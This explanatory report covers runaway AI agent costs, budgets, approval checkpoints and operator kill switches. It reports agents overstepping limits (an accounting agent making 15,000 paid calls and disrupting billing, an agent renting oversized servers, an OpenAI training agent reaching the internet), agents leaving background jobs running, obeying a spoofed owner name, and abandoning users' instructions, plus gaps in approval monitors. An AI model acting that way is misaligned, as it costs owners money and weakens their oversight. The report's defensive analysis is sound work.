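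An owner can also choose a much smaller context. If the software keeps only the last 20 messages, the 400-message exchange uses about 5.2 million tokens. Four million of these are fixed text, so shortening the instructions would save more than shortening the messages.

Many providers also charge less for cached input, which is text at the start of the context that the provider has already processed and stored. Caching suits a relay because each context begins with everything the same agent read on its previous turn. Only the agent's own last reply and the answer to it are new. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 400 messages cost about $4 instead of $33.

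Caching requires an exact match from the beginning of the text, so a changing timestamp at the top of the instructions would make the provider process the whole context again at full price. Dropping the oldest messages makes it reprocess everything after the fixed text at the start. Providers also delete cached text after a while, so a slow relay can cost more per message than a fast one.

| What the software does with the 400 messages | Tokens read | Total cost |
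|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of them in context | 16.0 million | $33 |
| Limits the context to 40,000 tokens | 13.0 million | $27 |
| Keeps only the last 20 messages | 5.2 million | $11 |
| Keeps all of them and uses caching | 16.0 million | $4 |

These methods make a relay cheaper but don't end it. They could also delay its discovery, since an owner is less likely to notice a $4 charge than a $33 one.

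### Bills from runaway agents

A few hundred short messages cost little. The large bills that have reached the news came from agents that made more expensive purchases.

An accounting agent reportedly ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes how a financial-services company had assigned the agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger. The agent found a corrupted null value, a database entry with no usable content, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software. The loop also disrupted live business transactions, because the agent had permission to change the company's billing databases.

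Churchill, who runs a small AI firm, reports the case secondhand, citing Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security division that draws on its own fieldwork. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) covers the same report for the news site Help Net Security. The company in the case is anonymous, so outsiders can't check its bill.

The charges average about $3.30 per call. At the prices in the relay example, that would pay for reading more than 1.6 million tokens per call, so the charges probably included services other than ordinary model use. The 400-message relay would have to run about 1,500 times to match the total charges.

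This was a single agent retrying a failed step, not a relay. Churchill argues that the agent should have stopped at the error and asked a person to look at the record.

In May 2026, an operator asked another agent to scan a network run by hobbyists, according to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site. The agent rented five large servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours. AWS later reduced it to $1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations. A token budget would not have capped most of this spending, because servers cost money whether or not a model is running.

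Such bills seem to be a small part of the reported damage from agents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, searched more than 7,200 public incident reports and verified 344 cases between September 2023 and May 2026, 188 of which involved no outside attacker. Its largest category, damage to real systems or finances, has 137 incidents. Cyera counts 10 of these as financial harm in a chart but 19 in the text, and both trading losses and runaway bills count as financial harm. The true number of runaway bills is probably much higher, since few people publicly report a loss as small as $30.

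### Requests that use no tokens

Agents can also use up a shared service's capacity without using many tokens. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

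One program that polls 30 times a second makes about 2.6 million requests a day. An agent may write it in one or two turns, and the program then runs without model calls, like the scripts that Ash left running. The agents' token use would look normal while everyone else waited for the queue.

Anthropic attributes such failures partly to the similarity of the agents. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. In another of its tests, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their shared code the same name. If one agent decides to poll faster because the queue is full, the others will probably do the same and fill the queue further.

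Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, though it says this depends on their instructions and how cooperative the model is. A waiting list kept by the queue's operator would be more dependable. If each agent has one place on the list and asking again doesn't improve it, frequent polling brings no advantage. A limit on requests per agent would then restrict programs that poll anyway.

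### One counter for the whole job

A budget, like a turn limit, can't end a relay if it resets with every message, so its count has to carry over from one run to the next. For a task with a clear beginning, such as writing a report, the budget can be attached to the task and cover every agent that works on it. A chat has no such beginning, so the owner has to attach the budget to something else, such as the conversation. The owner can also give each agent a daily budget, but that caps only the loss per day.

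Churchill recommends checking the budget before each paid action instead of reading a report afterwards. If the next call would exceed the limit, the software blocks it. He also suggests limiting the rate of calls, which might have stopped the accounting agent after a few hundred calls instead of 15,000.

Agents that check a budget at the same time can exceed it, just as agents in an OpenClaw group could exceed their 32 runs if runs weren't reserved first. Say the budget has 10 units left and two agents are each about to make a call that uses 8. Both see 10 and go ahead, so they use 16 units, 6 more than were left. Twenty agents doing the same would use 160. This is most likely when many similar agents react to the same event at once.

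To reserve money, the software checks the balance and sets aside 8 units for the first agent in a single step that nothing else can interrupt. That leaves 2 units, so the second agent has to wait or make a cheaper call. If the first call costs only 5 units, the software returns the other 3.

The reservation has to cover the most the call could cost. The software can count the tokens the model will read, but the length of the reply isn't known in advance. For the last message in the relay example, reading costs 14 cents. If the software allows replies of up to 8,000 tokens, it has to reserve another 8 cents for a reply that costs about 0.15 cents. A lower maximum would free most of that money for other agents, but it could cut off a long answer that somebody needs.

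A budget in money also depends on correct prices. If the provider raises a price and the software still uses the old one, the counter will show less than the owner owes. A token budget avoids this problem but counts all tokens equally, although in the example a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads and 50 times as much as a cached one.

The counter also has to be outside the agents' control. An agent that has the password for the model service can call the service directly, and the counter won't register the call. To prevent this, separate software can hold the password and make the calls for the agents.

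### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent often starts other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its work. If it has a budget of 100 units, it might give 40 to one sub-agent and 30 to another, and keep 30 for itself. The sub-agent with 40 can pass some of them on but can't create more. As long as each agent deducts what it gives away from its own share, the whole group can use at most 100 units, however many agents join.

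Copying the limit to each sub-agent removes this protection. If an agent with a limit of 100 units starts four sub-agents, and each of those starts four more, the 21 agents could together spend 2,100 units.

Giving each new agent a smaller budget doesn't cap the total either. If every sub-agent gets half as much as the agent that started it, the first four have 200 units between them and the next 16 have 400. AgentNet advertises shrinking budgets for its chains of agents, but these would cap the total only if the software also deducted each one from the parent agent's budget.

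Fixed shares can waste money, because one sub-agent may finish with 25 units left while another runs out just before the end. Letting all the agents draw on a common pool avoids this, but one agent in a loop can use up the money for the whole job. A compromise is to give each agent a share and return any unspent money to the pool.

Two owners usually can't share a counter because neither controls the other's software. A relay between their agents still ends when one budget runs out, unless a scheduled job restarts it. If their agents cost about the same per message, the owner with the larger budget can't lose much more than the other owner.

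### Alerts and hard stops

Cloud providers offer spending alerts and automatic actions that block further use, but both can come too late if they rely on billing data. AWS records a call to a model within minutes but may take a day to show its cost (InfoQ, 2026). Its automatic budget actions also have to wait for the next update of the budget data. According to a practitioner cited by InfoQ, someone with a stolen password could therefore use a model for hours before the block took effect, long enough to run up an entire $14,000 bill.

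Once spending crosses the threshold, the extra loss is roughly the spending rate multiplied by the delay. The accounting agent spent about $830 a minute. A block that came five minutes late would have cost its owner another $4,200, and an alert the next day would have saved nothing. A relay that costs $33 an hour spends less than $3 in five minutes, so a quick alert may be enough if someone reads it. If the relay starts on a Friday evening and the owner reads the alert on Monday, the delay is more than two days.

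InfoQ suggests setting alerts on call records instead of costs, which cuts the delay from a day to minutes. For an agent that keeps renting servers, this could prevent most of the bill. Monitoring the model service's costs separately also helps, because a jump in them may be too small to notice in the account's total.

Owners may also misunderstand what a spending limit does. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026), which summarizes reports by the news site The Register, mentions a Google Cloud customer in Sydney who was billed about 17,000 Australian dollars although he believed he had a $250 limit. The charges came from a compromised account rather than an agent, but an agent's owner could misunderstand a limit in the same way. An owner can test a limit by setting it to a few dollars and checking whether calls fail once spending reaches it.

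Even a hard limit at the provider is usually too broad to be the only budget. If it covers the whole account, one relay can use up the month's money and stop every other agent the owner runs. The limit is more useful as a last safeguard behind smaller budgets for individual jobs.

### Forty-five agents and a tight cap

A cap low enough to keep every relay to a few tokens can also cut off productive work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same task of finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents could coordinate on a shared forum, and they reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. The group used the model Claude Mythos Preview and found 266 flaws, using 27 million tokens.

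For comparison, Anthropic had agents running the same model work separately on assigned parts of the code. They found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 tokens per flaw. The group used about 100,000 per flaw.

The comparison overstates the benefit of cooperation. The separate agents had to search the core directories, but about half of the flaws the group found were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic judged that both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The group's agents could search wherever they expected to find the most flaws, which may account for much of their advantage.

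The results are still a good argument against a tight cap. The group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so a cap of 6.5 million tokens would have stopped it at about 64 flaws and missed about 200 more. The separate agents would not have found most of those, since only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results. No point in the 27 million tokens was clearly the right place to stop, and the right budget depends on how much finding another flaw is worth to the owner.

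The figure of 27 million tokens may also understate the total bill. Anthropic's graph counts "tokens sampled", which normally means text the model writes. If that is the meaning here, the count leaves out everything the 45 agents read on the forum and in the code. Reading made up nearly all of the cost in the relay example.

The right budget also depends on the model. A group of agents running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, so a budget that suits one model may be too large for another.

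### Releasing money as work progresses

An owner who can't predict what a job should cost can release the budget in installments and require some progress before releasing the next one. For the search for flaws, the software could release a million tokens at a time and continue only if the separate agent had accepted at least one new flaw since the last installment. Ash and Flux's exchange would have ended with the first installment unless they had shown a result that somebody wanted.

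The installments have to be large enough that a productive search is unlikely to find nothing in one by chance. The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens. If flaws came at random at that average rate, the chance of finding none in a given million tokens would be about 1 in 20,000. At the separate agents' rate of about three per million, the chance would be 4%, and over six installments the rule would stop a productive search about one time in five. Installments of two million tokens would reduce that risk to less than 1%, but a useless exchange could use twice as many tokens before the first check.

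Choosing what to measure is harder. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. The 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the game's code, and the 80 running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980. Few became part of the game, but a test that counted proposals would have kept releasing money.

Counting accepted changes would have distinguished these groups from those with newer models, which merged most of their proposals. But all the games were poor, since they ran too fast for human players and were hard to understand. Both counts measure activity in the code, so an owner would have needed a person or a program to try each game to find out whether it was playable.

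Standard monitoring tools check whether a service is running, how fast it responds and whether it produces errors, according to CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source cloud software. A relay passes all three checks because none of them measures progress. CNCF recommends asking why a task cost much more than usual and why an agent called the same tool repeatedly. These questions can reveal a loop, although a high cost may also mean that the task was difficult.

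Testing for progress also costs money, because the separate agent that judged the flaws used tokens. That agent could also make mistakes. Tasks such as writing a strategy or exploring an idea may produce no result to check for a long time, so they still need a total budget. Even a job that passes every test needs one if the owner can't afford to continue indefinitely.

### Work lost at a hard stop

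How much damage a hard stop does depends on how the agents store their results. The 45 agents reported their findings as they went, so stopping them would have lost at most the 45 investigations then under way. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could leave records split between the old system and the new one, which may be worse than never starting the move.

The software can reserve part of the budget for closing down. When only the reserve is left, it tells the agent to stop taking on new work, save its results and list what is unfinished. The reserve has to grow with the conversation, because each closing turn also rereads everything before it. In the relay example, a closing summary of 1,000 tokens would cost about 3 cents at the start and 15 cents after 400 messages. If the agent needs 10 turns at that point to put its files in order, the reserve has to be about $1.50.

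The agent may not follow the instruction to finish, so a hard stop is still needed when the money runs out. Saving work at regular intervals limits the loss to what the agent did after the last save.

Stopping model calls can also leave other charges running. If the agent that scanned the hobby network had reached a token limit after renting its five servers, the servers would have stayed on, and the agent, the only program with information about their purpose, could no longer have shut them down. The software that enforces the budget therefore needs a list of everything the agents have started, including servers, scheduled jobs and background scripts. It also needs a rule for handling each one, because shutting down a rented server stops the charges but may delete the only copy of the agent's results.

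## Human checkpoints and the agents' own decision to stop

A budget can cut off an exchange just before the work is finished, or let a pointless one continue until the money runs out. A person reading the messages can decide to end a pointless exchange sooner, and so can the agents. But the person has to be paying attention, and the agents need a way to stop.

### Where a checkpoint can sit

A human checkpoint before the exchange starts takes the least effort, because the owner has only one question to answer. In February, the software could have asked Chris Wendler, who owned Ash and Flux, whether the two agents could begin an open-ended conversation. But at that point he could have judged only the request, which looked harmless, so the question would have had to include a maximum cost or number of messages.

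A checkpoint after a set number of messages gives the owner an exchange to review. At a checkpoint after 20 messages, Wendler might have seen that the agents were starting to develop a coordination protocol and decided whether he wanted one.

With a spending threshold, checks become more frequent as messages become more expensive. The 400-message relay in the earlier cost example costs about $33. If the software checked with the owner after every $5, the first check would come after about 125 messages, and the sixth only about 40 messages after the fifth.

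The software can also require a person's approval before an agent makes a lasting change, such as creating a scheduled job. Flux's polling job would then have needed approval even if the conversation didn't. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic check reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists installing cron jobs among the actions this check blocks by default.

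Many systems ask for confirmation only when a task is done, so they never ask during an endless exchange between agents. People may also dislike being asked only at the end. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task.

### Held messages in Claude Code

Claude Code has a checkpoint for messages between a person's sessions. Some sessions require the person's permission before risky actions, and others don't. By default, a message between two sessions of the same kind goes straight through. If only one of them requires permission, the receiving session holds the message, regardless of which one sent it.

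A dialog then shows the sender and a preview of the message. Approving delivers only that message, and denying drops it. If nobody answers within five minutes, Claude Code closes the dialog and drops the message. The owner can change this deadline.

Suppose two such sessions are in a relay, and the owner approves the tenth message and leaves for the weekend. The eleventh waits five minutes for approval and disappears, which ends the relay. If the software showed a notice and delivered the message anyway, the relay could continue until Monday. At 10 messages a minute, that would be 38,400 messages in 64 hours.

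This design also discards useful messages if the owner is away. Claude Code reduces the damage by showing a notice in the sending session when a message expires, if that session is interactive and on the same computer. For a background session with no terminal attached, the dialog stays open until the owner returns, who then has a full five minutes to answer. The relay stays paused in the meantime.

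The default doesn't stop a relay between two sessions of the same kind, which are the only sessions someone will have if they use one permission mode everywhere. To cover that case, the owner can set at least one session to `hold`, which shows a notice for each incoming message but doesn't deliver it. Held messages don't expire, so if the owner later switches the session to `accept`, Claude Code releases them and the relay could start again. Another setting, `isolatePeerMachines`, requires approval before any message is sent to a session outside the owner's computer, even if the sending session skips other prompts.

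### The number of approvals

Asking a person to approve every message is practical only for short exchanges. Asking less often helps, but a fast relay can still produce more requests than anyone could answer. The table compares the 400-message relay with one running at the pair guard's limit of 28,800 messages a day.

| When the software asks | Approvals for 400 messages | Approvals for 28,800 messages |
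|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 1 | 1 |
| After every 20 messages | 20 | 1,440 |
| After every 200 messages | 2 | 144 |
| After 20, 40, 80, 160 messages and so on | 5 | 11 |

At 1,440 approvals a day, the owner would have to answer one every minute, day and night, which leaves no time to read the messages first. Reading the twenty messages before each approval, at about 110 words each, takes roughly nine minutes. That adds up to three hours for the short relay and 220 hours per day for the fast one, which would require about nine people reading around the clock.

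Doubling the interval keeps the number of questions low however long the relay lasts. But each approval covers as many messages as the agents have already sent. An owner who carelessly clicks "approve" at message 20,480 won't get another question until message 40,960.

### Approval without scrutiny

People often approve agents' requests without reading them closely. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but this doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Putting a dangerous request among the harmless ones would be a better test of whether users read them.

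A research vendor hired by Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers by replacing the text of one approval prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so they risked less than they would have on their own computers. Anthropic also used the result to argue for its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

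An owner who approved a relay every 20 messages would see the fiftieth prompt after 1,000 messages. The owner would also have a harder task than the testers, because a pointless message looks much less alarming than a command that deletes files.

Developers describe similar habits in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often, so warning people about the risk may not be enough. The sample wasn't representative, and the answers were self-reported.

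Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A prompt that shows only a preview of the latest message has the same fault, since the 300th message in a relay may look much like the third. The owner would learn more from the number of messages so far, the cost, and the name of whoever started the exchange.

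Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only show fatigue. A button for "always allow messages from Flux" would remove the checkpoint just when the owner was tired of it. They also recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. For a relay, that means offering "end this conversation" as well as "don't deliver this message".

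People seem to examine a whole proposal more carefully than a single step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the model presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of these rejections may only be requests for changes to the plan. Still, the difference is a reason to put the main checkpoint at the start, where the owner can judge the purpose and the maximum cost together.

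### Large groups of agents

Tom Davenport (2026), who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that a human in the loop is possible only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". He writes that no person or group of people could keep track of what more agents than that are doing, and he wants large swarms outlawed.

Davenport gives no measurement to support the limit of ten, and the number of agents is only a rough guide to the work involved. One person cannot follow two agents that exchange 28,800 messages a day, but might be able to follow a hundred agents that each deliver one finished result a day. Still, Davenport is right that it quite soon becomes impossible to read everything.

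The usual reply is to have people review only the exceptions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and compares two reviewers to illustrate how asking for more approvals can make oversight worse. One receives five requests and reads each carefully. The other is on the three-hundredth routine approval when a malicious action arrives, and clicks "approve".

Claude Code's auto mode works on this principle. When the automatic check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. The software asks the person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the session has no screen to ask on, the software ends the process.

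The automatic check wouldn't satisfy Davenport, who wants people to do the monitoring. In an early test on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorized, the check missed 17%. Written rules aren't obviously better. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance stopped fewer excessive actions than approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

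A check designed for dangerous actions would probably also let a relay pass, since none of the messages is dangerous. To catch relays, the rules for when to ask the owner have to include quantities. The software could ask when an exchange passes 200 messages or $10, or when an agent wants to create a scheduled job. An owner with a hundred pairs of agents would then hear only about the few that met one of these conditions.

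### Halting by operators

The company that operates a model can stop an exchange by refusing to run the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from November 18, 2026, describes a central system called Control Room that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers the company's research jobs, including those in which agents work on training or evaluation tasks.

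The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job may still run and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room works again.

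Such a stop would suit a relay because it works no matter what triggers the next run, but it wouldn't by itself end a background script like Ash's. Control Room also doesn't cover OpenAI's public services, which have their own emergency procedures, so it wouldn't stop a relay between two customers' agents.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or program decides to stop the job, and an incident two months earlier shows how long that can take. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet on September 20. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A relay at 10 messages a minute would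 produce about six more messages in 35 seconds and 1,500 in two and a half hours.

### The owner's consent

If the software had required the owner's consent, the non-owner could not have started the February relay at Wendler's expense without asking him. The same rule would have required consent for the earlier request that led to Ash's endless scripts.

Consent is useful only if the software can verify who gave it. In another case study by Shapira and colleagues, a non-owner changed their Discord display name to "Chris". In their existing channel, Ash detected that the user ID was not Wendler's and refused. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name and followed instructions to shut down and delete its own files. The software should therefore check the user ID, which stays the same when someone changes their display name, rather than leave the check to the model.

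The software also has to record who started an exchange. After the first message in a relay, another agent's message triggers each run, so the non-owner no longer appears as the sender. Anthropic describes a similar problem when one agent gives work to another. The instruction looks to the second agent like a request from the user, so everything in it seems authorized. Claude Code's auto mode therefore checks the work when the first agent hands it over. Similarly, Claude Code never treats a message from another session as the user's consent.

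A strict consent rule would also block ordinary cooperation. When Doug warned Mira that a researcher's request looked suspicious, nobody had asked the two agents to discuss it. Under a rule that the owner must approve every exchange, the warning would have waited, perhaps until after Mira had received another such request. Narrower rules do less harm:

| When the owner must consent | The February relay | Doug's warning to Mira |
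|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange between agents | Doesn't start without consent | Waits for the owner |
| Before an exchange that a non-owner requests | Doesn't start without consent | Goes through |
| Before an exchange continues past 20 messages | Pauses after 20 messages | Goes through, and the agents probably finish |

The second rule fits these two cases best, but it doesn't stop a relay that the owner starts and forgets. The third rule also stops that kind of relay, but it allows 20 unwanted messages each time. An owner can use both rules.

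If the agents have different owners, each can give consent only for their own agent, so one refusal is enough to prevent the relay.

### Agents that try to stop

Ash and Flux ended their relay without human help by turning off their own scheduled jobs. Copies of Claude Opus 4 ended their free conversations after about seven turns when they had the option. So agents do sometimes stop by themselves, but in both cases they had a way to end the exchange.

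Ash had no such means in a dispute a few days before the relay. It had published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them objected, rejected each of Ash's remedies, and then demanded that it leave the Discord server. Ash agreed, but only an administrator could remove it. Because it couldn't mute the channel, it kept answering people even after announcing over a dozen times that it was done. Shapira and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly calibrated agent would fail here without an explicit way to opt out.

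The "no reply" marker in current OpenClaw would have let Ash stay silent, but only after reading each message. If each message came with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, ignoring it would still cost the owner at least 2 cents at the prices in the earlier example. Muting the sender in the software would cost nothing, because the message would never reach the model.

A mute button has its own risks. During the dispute, Ash also turned away people who had nothing to do with it. An agent that muted a whole channel because of one person would also shut out uninvolved people, and an agent that could mute its owner would be hard to correct. A safer version would mute one sender for a limited time, tell the owner, and never apply to the owner's messages. The dispute ended with a message from Ash's owner, Wendler. Ash had been promising to leave for more than an hour, but when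 Wendler told it that it didn't have to, it immediately agreed to stay.

An agent with the right tools still has to recognize that it should stop. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could carry out parts of a task independently but could not reliably tell when to hand a decision to the owner. Ash fit that judgment when it left its endless scripts running despite listing the dangers.

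### Three agents with conflicting tasks

Newer models may be better at ending unproductive exchanges. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which three agents had to convert the same program to three programming languages. In each episode, all three agents ran on the same model and started with no information about each other. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

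Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: one agent ended the conflict by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict never ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

In some of the Mythos 5 episodes, the three agents agreed on a truce only after one of them had won by force and then reversed this. Anthropic also found that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at coordinating, since it can take forceful action more quickly.

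The test provides little evidence about relays, because agents in a conflict have reasons to stop that agents in a relay lack. Each agent in the test can detect that its work isn't succeeding, and all three can recognize when they have reached a settlement. In a relay, every message gets a friendly answer and nothing fails. The tendency to consider the other side, which helps agents reach a truce, might even prolong a relay by making each agent more likely to reply.

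Agents can also settle a dispute in a way their users didn't choose. In many of the truces, they asked for a person to intervene, which turns the agents' decision into a human checkpoint. But in several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which programming language made the program run best, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.
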